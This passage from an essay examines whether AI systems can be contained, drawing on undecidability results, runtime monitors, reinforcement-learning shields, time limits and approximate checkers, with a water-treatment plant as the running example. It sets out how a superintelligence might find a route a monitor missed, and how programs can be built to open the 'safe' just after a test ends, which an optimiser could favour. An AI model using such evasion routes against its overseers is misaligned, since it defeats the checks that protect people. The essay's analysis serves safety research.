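4. The program outputs x, so K(x) is no greater than that length. But T is sound and has proved that K(x) is greater than n. For large n, both cannot be true.

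The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record whose complexity exceeds a given bound. The theorem concerns proofs of "x complies and x is complex", while a verifier only has to prove "x complies". Similarly, it is easy to prove that 7 is odd, even though nobody can yet prove "7 is odd and Goldbach's conjecture is true".

Hasan's proof doesn't use any fact about compliance. If we delete P(x) from every step, the argument still works, and the result is Chaitin's theorem that a theory cannot prove that any particular string has very high complexity.

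The waterworks provides a counterexample to the corollary. Suppose a record contains a million noisy sensor readings and a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, and the policy allows at most 4. The noise can make the record as complex as we like, but to prove compliance we only need to compare 2 with 4. A simple theory can do this for every compliant record of this kind. Hasan assumes that compliant records are plentiful, which holds here because the readings can vary without affecting compliance.

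Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each record, which is sensible but would not help if the corollary were true. By Hasan's definition, the verifier certifies a record if the theory contains a proof that the record complies, so a record that the verifier does not certify has no proof to attach.

Compliance with some policies can be unprovable. If the system outputs a program, and the policy forbids that program from ever opening the safe, the arguments of Turing and Gödel apply. High complexity isn't the cause, since the same problem arises for a machine with only 215 states that searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms.

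### Being able to run any program

Alfonseca and colleagues base their argument about the particular machine on their Assumption 2, that a superintelligence can simulate a universal machine. They treat the superintelligence as if it were therefore as hard to judge as all programs together. In support, they quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine".

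CSER uses the same remark against them. A person could work through any program by hand, but we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to do for reasons. Similarly, designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. The comparison shows that a wide range of possible behaviour need not make actual behaviour unpredictable, but its value is limited because nobody can prove that a person is harmless either.

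A machine can also run arbitrary programs without giving them access to the world. A superintelligence could run a contractor's software in a simulation of the waterworks, where an order to open a valve would not open a real one. To behave like HaltHarm, the superintelligence would also have to make a harmful action depend on whether the software stopped.

Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that real machines have no instruction labelled HarmHumans for a designer to delete. Opening a valve is usually useful but sometimes disastrous, and a general system may need to write and run software that its designers have never seen. CSER answers that a system would mostly run routines that are likely to end and to help with its task, which is plausible but not a guarantee. To get a guarantee, a designer could let new software control the pumps only if it came with a proof that it stayed within the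 specification. This would exclude some harmless software, perhaps including some that the system needed.

### Neural networks and the loops around them

Today's leading AI systems contain neural networks. One pass through a fixed network always ends, because it consists of a set number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. The halting problem therefore doesn't arise for a single pass, although the output may still be harmful. Testing every input up to a given length would show, in principle, whether any of them leads to a forbidden output, even if there are far too many to test in practice.

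On each pass, a language model produces a token, roughly a word or part of a word, which the software adds to the text before the next pass. This normally ends when the model outputs a stop signal or the text reaches a maximum length. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model can become part of a universal computer if the text has no maximum length.

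The proof uses a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963 whose memory is a string of symbols. At each step in this version, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the string's first symbol. The researchers designed a set of 2,027 rules that simulates a universal Turing machine, and found a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. The software around Gemini shows it two symbols at a time and stores the growing string.

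In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the set to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model apply them all. They fixed the model's settings so that the same input always gave the same output, and each step depends on only two symbols. The 1,857 successful tests therefore prove that the model will simulate the universal machine correctly on every input, for as long as the process runs and has enough memory. But even though we know exactly what the model does at each step, no program can determine, for every input, whether the simulation will stop.

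Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same result with untrained networks, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were still random. They trained separate networks to translate the symbols into inputs that made each random network give the right responses. Since even an untrained network can have the ability to simulate any program, we learn almost nothing from this ability about whether a system is intelligent or dangerous. Under Assumption 2, however, it would count towards making a machine uncontainable.

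In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single fixed transformer, the usual type of language model, is not Turing complete if it calculates with limited precision, even if it writes out its reasoning at any length. For instance, no such model can do exact arithmetic on expressions of every length, partly because rounding errors blur the positions of symbols in a very long text. But their transformer has to process the whole growing text, while Schuurmans and colleagues show the model only a small part at a time, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

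Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent that combines transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop can match any Turing machine. *Neural Paging* (2026) gives a similar proof for language models with an external memory that can grow. An agent that can write code, run it and save the results has the same power more directly, since it could run the Goldbach program. All these results assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has.

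The part of Assumption 2 about simulating any program is therefore realistic for agents, except for the memory it assumes. But whether an agent would do harm when some program stops depends on how it was trained and what it is allowed to control. Training makes CSER's advice to write transparent code harder to follow, because engineers do not choose a network's weights one by one and cannot easily rewrite them to make a proof possible. CSER also warns that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice. Engineers do write the loop around the network, though, and can decide whether the code that loop runs can control the pumps.

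## Can a system correct bad decisions without predicting everything?

An engineer can build a correction system into the loop around a model. The containment proof allows this, because it rules out only a checker that always finishes and is both sound and complete. A checker that doesn't have to be complete can guarantee safety by blocking everything, so the practical value of a sound correction system depends on how much it can let through.

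Schneider described this trade-off for computer security in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Enforcing a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the original rule, but the strictest possible rule permits nothing. Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) studies gates that approve or block an AI agent's actions. It measures lost usefulness as the probability that the gate alters an action that already complied with the rules, which is 1 for a gate that blocks every action.

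### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle examines three rules that a gatekeeper might apply to a program before it runs. The program must never open the safe. It must keep a secret, which means that the report it publishes must read the same whichever of two secret memos it received. And it must eventually answer every customer. Finite evidence can confirm some verdicts under these rules but not others:

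| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Keep the secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

Secrecy is harder to check than the rule about the safe, because no method can confirm every leak. Let T be any program, and suppose another program publishes "done" when it receives memo A. When it receives memo B, it runs T and publishes "done" only if T halts. If T halts, the two reports match and nothing leaks. If T never halts, memo B produces a blank report, so a reader can tell which memo the program received. A method that confirmed every leak would therefore confirm every case in which T never halts, which no method can do.

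It is no easier to confirm that a program follows the secrecy rule. A program could run T and publish the memo itself if T halts, so it would keep the secret only if T never halts.

Similar constructions work for the customers. A program that runs T and answers customers only once T halts breaks the rule exactly when T never halts. To show that compliance is not confirmable either, Pérez-Acle uses a program that runs T for n steps when customer number n arrives, and answers unless T has halted by then. Everyone gets an answer if T never halts, but if T halts at step 1,000, customer 1,000 and all later customers never get one.

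A more general theorem covers every rule that classifies programs only by their visible behaviour. A category of programs is confirmable exactly when a computer can list finite records of behaviour such that a program belongs to the category if and only if its behaviour contains one of those records. Membership must therefore become certain after a finite amount of behaviour, whatever the program does later. "Has opened the safe" is confirmable, but "has never opened the safe" is not, because the program might open it at the next step. "Answers every customer" is not confirmable either, because a finite record covers only finitely many customers.

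If a rule about visible behaviour permits some programs and forbids others, a program that runs for ever without doing anything visible must fall into one of those two categories. No method can confirm every program in that category, because a program that has been silent so far may later do something that puts it in the other. So under any such rule, at most one of the two categories can be fully confirmed.

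Pérez-Acle advises rule-makers to require programs to do something visible that a finite record can confirm, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. This has limited value for preventing harm, since a program at the waterworks could publish its statement and then poison the water. For rules that contain "never", Pérez-Acle recommends restricting which programs may run, controlling them while they run, or limiting how long they run.

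### Approving only what you need

Restricting which programs may run means rejecting some safe ones. Every sound checker fails to certify its own version of q, the program that opens the safe only if the checker certifies it. It also misses infinitely many other safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, an engineer could add them as special cases and get a sound checker that certifies every safe program, which is impossible because that checker would miss its own version of q.

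Pérez-Acle built a q for each of four simple sound checkers, which had between 64 and 409 characters of code. Each q was longer than its checker by fewer than 950 characters. No checker certified its q, and none of the four q programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

A waterworks has no use for q, so it loses nothing by rejecting it. It only has to admit the programs that do its work. Pérez-Acle therefore separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may but need not admit. An approved list is satisfactory if it contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden program. In symbols, this is O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where O is the set of programs it must admit, A is the approved list and P is the set of permitted programs.

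A gatekeeper can meet this condition and give a verdict on every program exactly when some decidable list A satisfies the condition. If only a confirmable list satisfies it, the gatekeeper can still admit every program it must, but it may never give a verdict on some of the others. If the gatekeeper must admit every program that never opens the safe, then A has to equal P, and no suitable list exists. If it only has to admit programs with two instructions, one to load a number and one to return it, it can recognise them by reading their code.

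Pérez-Acle measured how many permitted machines are left out by very simple lists of approved machines. He classified every machine with three, four or five states in a small model of computation. One list included only machines with no instruction to open the safe. It contained no unsafe machines, but the share of permitted machines it included fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. For secrecy, a list of machines that never publish anything included 35.3% of permitted machines at three states and 10.9% at five. For the duty to answer, a list of machines without loops included all the permitted ones.

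These losses occur because the lists are crude. The machines are finite, so a better checker could classify all of them correctly, and Pérez-Acle says the figures do not measure "a cost forced by undecidability". The figures also count every machine equally, whether or not anyone would want to use it. The first list rejects a safe machine only if the machine contains an instruction to open the safe and never reaches that instruction, and a programmer who wants approval can delete it.

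Approved lists are already in everyday use. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which runs small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe. Another example is proof-carrying code, where each program comes with a proof and the gatekeeper only has to check that proof.

### Waiting until the harmful step

A correction system can also let a program run without predicting what it will do, and intervene only when the next step would break a rule. Schneider's example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with only two states. It starts in a state that permits every step, and moves to the other state when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

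Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules like "Never open the safe", where any violation happens by some definite step and can't be undone afterward. "Everyone who pays gets served" is not a safety property, because there is no definite moment at which a shop that keeps a customer waiting has broken the rule. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else after a customer pays, but the shop may then do nothing.

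Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared monitors with checkers that must accept or reject a program before it runs. Such a checker can block every program that violates a rule, and no others, only if the rule is decidable. One undecidable rule is that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of its memory, which represent the part of a disk that starts the computer. A monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the program when it is about to make a forbidden write.

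The same method works on HaltHarm, the program from the containment proof that does harm if another program, T, halts. Suppose a monitor at the waterworks blocks any order that would raise the chlorine above a fixed limit. The monitor lets T run without a time limit and blocks the order if HaltHarm tries to add a poisonous dose. Nobody has to know in advance whether T halts, so the halting problem doesn't prevent the monitor from working.

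Hamlen and colleagues show that a correction system can even enforce some rules when neither violations nor compliance can be confirmed. In their example, a directory contains a secret file, and every program must behave exactly as it would if the file did not exist. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with what the program would have done without the file. But an engineer can rewrite each program so that any list of the directory's contents omits the file. Programs that would have reacted to the file no longer can, and other programs behave as before, so the engineer does not need to determine which programs would have reacted.

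Schneider's monitors work only if the monitor can stop the program, the program cannot alter the monitor, and the monitor intercepts every route to the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply hidden. A superintelligence would presumably be better than its designers at finding a route they had missed. If it found one, the theorem about monitors would still be true, but the waterworks would no longer satisfy its assumptions.

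### A shield for a water tank

Some of the clearest guarantees come from shields, which replace actions that could take a system out of a set of safe states. Researchers often use them in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that the learner has to try new actions to gather information, so letting it discover the dangerous ones for itself is risky.

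In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed computing the shield from a specification and a simplified world model before learning begins. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe.

Suppose that a tank must always hold between 0 and 10 litres. At each step, an open valve adds 1 or 2 litres and a closed valve removes 1 or 2 litres. The learner chooses whether the valve is open or closed, but it does not control which amount flows. The shield follows two rules:

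- It permits "open" only if the tank holds 8 litres or less, because 8 + 2 = 10.
- It permits "closed" only if the tank holds 2 litres or more, because 2 − 2 = 0.

At every level from 0 to 10 litres, the learner is permitted at least one of these actions. Below 2 litres the valve must be open, above 8 it must be closed, and in between the learner can choose. Every permitted action leads from one safe level to another, so if the tank starts at a safe level, it stays at one for ever. "The tank holds between 0 and 10 litres" is therefore an invariant.

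Suppose the learner tries to flood the tank by choosing "open" at every step. Starting from 5 litres, the level might rise to 7, then 8, then 10. The shield then closes the valve, and the level falls to 8 or 9. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner makes its choices, so it holds for a random program, a neural network that is still changing, or a superintelligence, as long as the learner can affect the tank only through the valve. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields in general as treating the existing controller as a black box.

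The proof does depend on how much water can enter the tank. If a surge adds 3 litres while the valve is open, a tank at 8 litres rises to 11. An engineer who expected such surges could permit "open" only up to 7 litres, which would restrict the learner slightly more. But the shield cannot guarantee safety during a surge that its world model excludes.

This shield also can't keep the tank safe by switching the learner off. With the valve closed, the level of a full tank falls below zero in the model within 11 steps. If the learner is still calculating when the next step is due, perhaps because it is running a program that never halts, the shield has to set the valve itself.

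Looking one step ahead is enough for this tank, but in other cases the shield must look further. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. They also mention a rule that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If each step of our tank takes a second, opening a closed valve under this rule means three additions of up to 2 litres, so the shield can permit it only at 4 litres or below. From 5 litres, the tank could not overflow in the first two seconds, but it could in the third.

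The general method assumes that every action will have the worst outcome the world model permits. The computer starts with all the states that the specification allows and removes any state from which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. Removing one state may leave another without a safe action, so the computer repeats the process until no more states need to be removed. This always ends if the model has finitely many states. The shield then permits every action that is certain to lead to a state in the remaining set.

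Relative to its own world model, such a shield is sound and complete, meaning that it blocks an action exactly when the environment could then force a violation. This doesn't contradict the containment proof, because the shield only has to classify actions, such as opening a valve, in a model with finitely many states, rather than arbitrary programs.

The model can be much simpler than the world, as long as it includes every way the world might affect the quantities in the specification. Our tank's model leaves out the temperature of the water, the colour of the pipes and the entire learner. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation needed to construct a shield depends on the specification and this simplified model, not on the parts of the system that are irrelevant to safety.

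Even a simplified model can be hard to get right. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) note that long-term guarantees traditionally require a complete model of the environment. They instead train a system to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields from samples of how the environment behaves, so its guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

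Designers can also tolerate some risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to cross a slippery grid beside a pool of lava. With shields that had risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it still had a few accidents. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept having accidents throughout training.

### What correction requires

These examples suggest three conditions for correcting a system without predicting everything it will do: someone has defined the bad state, the correction system detects the danger in time, and a safe alternative exists.

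A program must be able to apply the definition to its measurements, so "more than 10 litres" qualifies but "harm to humans" does not. Ray describes an AI assistant that sends emails and makes payments for its user. A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by adding up the amounts. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is much harder to enforce, because only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information.

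Ray shows that the information a judge has determines the best possible trade-off between missing harmful messages and blocking harmless ones. Blocking a message may change what the assistant tries next, so tests on an assistant without a gate may not show how well the gate will work.

Recognising danger in time is difficult when an action is irreversible. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor can detect the violation, but too late to prevent it. To prevent it, the service would have to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the program would ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem.

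So undecidability becomes a problem again when a decision can't be reversed and is safe only if something never happens afterwards. Suppose the superintelligence at the waterworks proposes new software for a pumping station. Operators don't need to predict all of the software's orders to the pumps if they can block each one. But if they could never remove or override the software after installing it, they would have to reject it unless they had a proof covering everything it might do.

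A timely warning helps only if there is a safe alternative. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor whose only response is to stop a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must never stop. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Any violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. Many duties at a waterworks are like this. If a hospital must never be without water for more than ten minutes, shutting down the controller may cause the violation that the correction system is meant to prevent.

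Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. A gate cannot retract a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks payments in advance, it also blocks those that would have been confirmed. A system that could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Designers can therefore sometimes create a safe alternative by making an action reversible or delaying its effect.

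### Effects that spread through the outside world

Some critics argue that a superintelligence could never meet these conditions, because its effects would spread through the outside world in ways that no correction system could track. They focus mainly on machines that maintain and reproduce their own parts without human help, and on what happens over decades or centuries.

They begin by describing control as a loop. The system has to sense its surroundings, model them, simulate the effects of possible actions, compare those effects with what people need, and correct any that would do harm. Each stage has limits. Sensors detect only a small fraction of what happens. In a chaotic system, a difference too small to measure can grow into a large one. There is always a delay between a measurement and the response, during which an effect may spread out of reach. The monitoring equipment also has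 physical effects, which would need monitoring too.

The critics compare this with the invention of the aeroplane. The Wright brothers could test how the wings responded and estimate the risk of a crash, but they could not have foreseen or corrected all of aviation's effects on society, which later included the dropping of nuclear bombs.

This argument is informal, and parts of it set a higher standard for a correction system than safety requires. A shield doesn't have to track every effect. The tank's shield can ignore ripples and doesn't have to predict whether 1 or 2 litres will flow, because it needs only an upper limit on the flow and a new measurement at each step. Chaos makes long-range forecasts unreliable, but a system that measures again before each decision may not need one. The regress of monitors is also less serious than it sounds, because a monitor can be far simpler than what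 it monitors. Engineers can check a program that compares a water level with 8 much more thoroughly than they can check the learner.

The argument is stronger for harms that nobody has defined or thought to measure. Suppose the superintelligence keeps the chlorine within its legal limit, but the treated water slowly changes the chemistry of a river downstream. If the specification covers only the pipes, the shield will permit every step. The damage may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it. Adding the river to the specification would deal with this case, but the critics argue that a sufficiently powerful machine would affect far more things than anyone could list. For a goal as broad as human survival, nobody has a world model known to include every route to disaster.

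Some researchers reply that a superintelligence with the right goals would notice and avoid such side effects, and do so better than any human regulator. That could be true, but relying on it gives up the main advantage of a shield, which is that the guarantee holds whatever the learner's goals are. People would instead have to trust the machine's goals and predictions.

The critics accept that control doesn't have to be complete, but ask whether the control available would be enough. The answer depends on how much people allow the machine to affect. If the machine controls only a single valve, a shield can keep a tank from overflowing no matter how intelligent the machine is. If it can also build factories, release organisms and copy itself onto other computers, its designers would need a safe limit for each of these actions, and a single mistake in some of them might be irreversible.

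## Do finite machines, time limits or a small error rate remove the obstacle?

The impossibility proofs assume that programs have unlimited memory and time and that the checker must never err. Real computers have limited memory, engineers can stop a program after an hour, and people accept small risks from cars and medicines. If any of these differences removed the obstacle, the proofs would matter much less in practice.

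### What limited memory changes

A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible states, since each bit is either 0 or 1. If it runs a program that receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so a return to an earlier state means it will repeat the same loop forever. Within 2ᵐ steps, it must either halt or return to an earlier state. Safety is therefore decidable for such machines, because a checker can run the program for 2ᵐ steps, and if the safe is still closed by then, it will stay closed.

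Limiting the length of programs would not remove the obstacle. For any length, a finite table lists which programs are safe, but Pérez-Acle points out that no single program can produce the tables for every length. If one could, it could decide whether any program is safe by looking it up.

The Goldbach program is short, for instance, but nobody knows whether it is harmless. If its numbers were limited to 64 bits, it could search only up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, less than five times as far as mathematicians have already checked. Finishing that search would show whether this limited version is harmless, even if Goldbach's conjecture remained open.

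But 2ᵐ grows very quickly. A computer with 300 bits of memory, less than it takes to store this sentence, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Machines built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always halt. It assumes that a judge is already available, meaning a program that decides whether the system's output is acceptable for a given input. If the system always halts and every input has L bits, a checker can run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output, which makes it decidable whether the system satisfies the judge on every input.

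The fixed input length is essential. The paper's 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, claims that making halting decidable also makes a system's other properties decidable, but this is not true if inputs can have any length. The railway programs of Englert and colleagues always finish quickly, yet no checker can correctly decide, for every such program, whether it is safe on all inputs.

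Trying 2ᴸ inputs is rarely practical, so Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge while the system operates. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with one that the judge accepts. This method works like a shield that doesn't look ahead, and it requires an acceptable replacement for every input. Its protection is only as good as the judge. Suppose the judge at the waterworks approves any increase in the chlorine dose of up to 1 milligram per litre. Five increases of 1 milligram per litre in a row would push the dose over a limit of 4. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

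Another proposal is to build large systems out of parts with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. This is easy for halting, because a neural network with a fixed number of layers halts if every layer does. Safety is harder to preserve. Two dosing units that each add at most 3 milligrams per litre would each respect a limit of 4, but together they could add 6. A designer would have to prove that each way of combining parts is safe, and proving that the system halts doesn't show this.

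An agent that runs a language model in a loop might never halt, even though each pass through the model does. The preprint's remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The suggested limit is about 2⁸⁰ steps, with few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. This step limit is so high that a computer checking a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to check them all.

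The preprint also suggests reducing a system's reward if the system runs for too long. This gives the system a reason to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will, whereas a counter that the system can't alter does. As the preprint concedes, making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, and the check may show that the system is unsafe.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The argument uses a 1950 theorem by the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as tanks and the pipes that connect them. A sentence like "every tank has a pipe to another tank" is true in some structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

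1. For any Turing machine T, write a sentence that describes a complete run of T. The objects stand for moments in time and squares of the tape. The relations record T's state, its position and the symbols on the tape. The sentence requires that T starts correctly, follows its rules at each step and eventually halts.
2. If T halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If T never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure.
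3. Suppose a program could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures. Whenever T never halts, the negation of T's sentence would eventually appear on the list.
4. The program would therefore confirm every case in which a machine never halts, and no program can do that.

The theorem is correct but doesn't refute Melo and colleagues. A program can check a single finite structure by examining it exhaustively, as Gumbau Mezquita grants. The problem is undecidable only when one program must handle structures of every finite size, of which there are infinitely many. Someone who builds a computer with m bits of memory has one size to check, and even the set of all computers with at most m bits is finite.

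Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself could move to a configuration nobody has checked. This reply has some force if the system can rent more computers or store data elsewhere, because m is then no longer fixed. Engineers could keep m fixed if they could enforce a limit on the total hardware the system uses.

Even without such a limit, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for every sentence. Some sentences have proofs that cover all sizes, just as the proof for the water tank's shield covers learners of any size.

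### A program that defeats fast checkers

A time limit also makes safety decidable. Suppose engineers stop every program after T steps, so they only need to know whether a program would open the safe before then. A checker can find out by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where opening the safe has no effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can get the right answer for every program much sooner by reading the program's text instead.

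1. Suppose a checker D always gives the right answer to the question "does program p keep the safe closed for its first T steps?"
2. Build a program d that contains D and the number T, and can refer to its own text. It runs D on d and T, then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D outputs "yes", d opens the safe. If D outputs "no", d stops and leaves the safe closed.
3. Suppose D finishes early enough for d to act before step T. If D outputs "yes", d opens the safe in time to make D wrong. If D outputs "no", the safe stays closed, and D is wrong again.
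4. D is never wrong, so D must finish too late for d to act before step T. Running D must use up nearly all of the T steps.

On an ordinary computer, d needs only a fixed number of steps to carry out each step of D, so D's running time is at least a fixed fraction of T once T is large. The text of d can still be very short, because most of it stays the same when T changes, and even a T of one trillion takes only 40 bits to write down.

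A correct checker must output "yes" for d, because d would keep the safe closed after a "no". After a "yes", d opens the safe just after step T. The verdict is still correct, but it protects people only if something stops the program at step T.

Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that only searched its text for the instruction to open the safe, were wrong about the programs built to defeat them at every time limit.

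So even with a time limit, a checker that always gives a correct verdict can be faster than a sandbox only by a constant factor in the worst case. Any checker faster than that must sometimes be wrong or decline to give a verdict. This result doesn't cover the average program, and a waterworks would lose nothing if the checker declined to give a verdict on d.

If a finite machine's program has m bits of memory and has not opened the safe in 2ᵐ steps, it never will, so a time limit of T = 2ᵐ is enough to determine whether it ever opens the safe. By the same theorem, any checker that never errs takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps at this time limit on some program whose text is only about m bits long. If m is 80, the check again takes millions of years.

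But that program runs the checker, so it may need more than m bits of memory. For programs that stay within m bits, Pérez-Acle proves a minimum for the checker's memory, not its time. The checker needs more than m bits minus an allowance that depends on the length of its text. If it needed less, a program could run the checker within m bits and do the opposite of what it predicted.

Checking a computer with m bits of memory takes only about 2m bits, half to simulate the program and half to count up to 2ᵐ steps. Melo and colleagues claim that it takes a much larger computer, but the difficulty is the time needed to count that high.

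### Claims that a new algorithm could overturn

The proof of the time-limit theorem uses no unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, so no future algorithm can overturn it. Many other claims about how much computation checking requires depend on such assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the best known turned out to be false.

3-SAT is a puzzle about n variables that can each be true or false. Given a list of three-part conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies them all. Engineers often translate questions about circuits and programs into 3-SAT puzzles. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero.

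The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of at most a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), which is below cn for any c above zero once n is large enough. Results that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

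This is a reason not to treat "nobody knows a faster method" as "no faster method exists", especially when the system is a superintelligence that might find one. It does not by itself give engineers a fast safety checker, because the factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is still close to 1 for a million variables.

The same care applies to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that, for some specifications, checking even one fixed finite system takes exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that it can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way.

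The assumption that P ≠ PSPACE is widely believed but unproved. Even if it is true, it shows only that some of these checks cannot run in polynomial time. They might still run in a time between polynomial and exponential, as the new algorithms for 3-SAT do.

We don't know whether checking a program confined to m bits of memory must take exponential time. Proving that it must, for programs whose text is also about m bits long, would establish that P ≠ PSPACE. The obvious method takes 2ᵐ steps for these programs, but nobody has ruled out a much faster one.

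### Being right nearly all the time

Alfonseca and colleagues are right that approximate checkers can have arbitrarily small error rates. Suppose a gatekeeper receives programs at random from a fixed source, runs each one for H steps, and approves it if the safe is still closed. It makes a mistake only if the program opens the safe after step H. Every program that opens the safe does so at some definite step, so the share that open it after step H falls towards zero as H increases. A large enough H therefore brings the error rate below any chosen level above zero.

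But no program can calculate a suitable H for every error rate if the source can produce every program. Suppose a program has a one in a billion chance of arriving, and we calculate an H that keeps the error rate below one in a billion. If this program opened the safe after step H, that error alone would raise the rate to at least one in a billion. So if the safe is still closed at step H, this program will never open it. We could repeat this for any program with a known chance of arriving, and so decide whether it will ever open the safe, which no program can decide in general.

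An error rate over random programs also differs from an error rate for each program. Pérez-Acle considers a checker that flips coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least two thirds for every program. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict would make errors as rare as we liked, but no such checker can exist for an undecidable question.

The proof replaces the checker with a program that flips no coins. This program would work through every possible sequence of the checker's coin flips, first for one step, then for two, and so on, adding up the probability that the checker had already given each verdict. The right verdict's total would eventually exceed one half, while the wrong one's could never exceed a third. The program could therefore output the first verdict whose total exceeded one half, and so decide an undecidable question.

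### Random programs and chosen programs

To see how often ordinary programs are unsafe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest unsafe programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

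These results exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify as safe or unsafe, and some of these might misbehave only after many steps. Even so, about 35,000 of the programs were unsafe, so the 128-step test performed very well on this population.

For the rule about keeping a secret, extending the test beyond 64 steps did not reduce the share of compliant programs that it wrongly rejected, which was up to 0.37%. The rejected programs published the same endless report whichever memo they received, but at a speed that depended on the memo, so one copy of the report was longer than the other wherever the test stopped.

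The 128-step test is easy to defeat. One of Pérez-Acle's programs counts down from a number d and then opens the safe at step 2d + 3. If d is 63, that is step 129, one step after the test ends. Random programs rarely do anything like this, partly because the largest number in their instructions was 7, and a simple countdown from 7 ends at step 17.

An optimiser searches for whatever scores best on some measure, so the programs it finds are not a random sample. Suppose it searches a million programs, of which 16,000 are unsafe, and a test catches all but ten of the unsafe ones. A program chosen at random from those that passed would have about a 1 in 98,000 chance of being unsafe. But if those ten score highest because they save time by skipping a safety step after the test ends, the optimiser will pick one of them every time, although nobody designed it to evade the test.

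Training can also favour safe programs, if designers reward simplicity or penalise programs that are hard to analyse. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger in a superintelligence. A low error rate on random programs would be reassuring only if the system's proposals resembled random programs, which is unlikely for a system that searches for effective plans.

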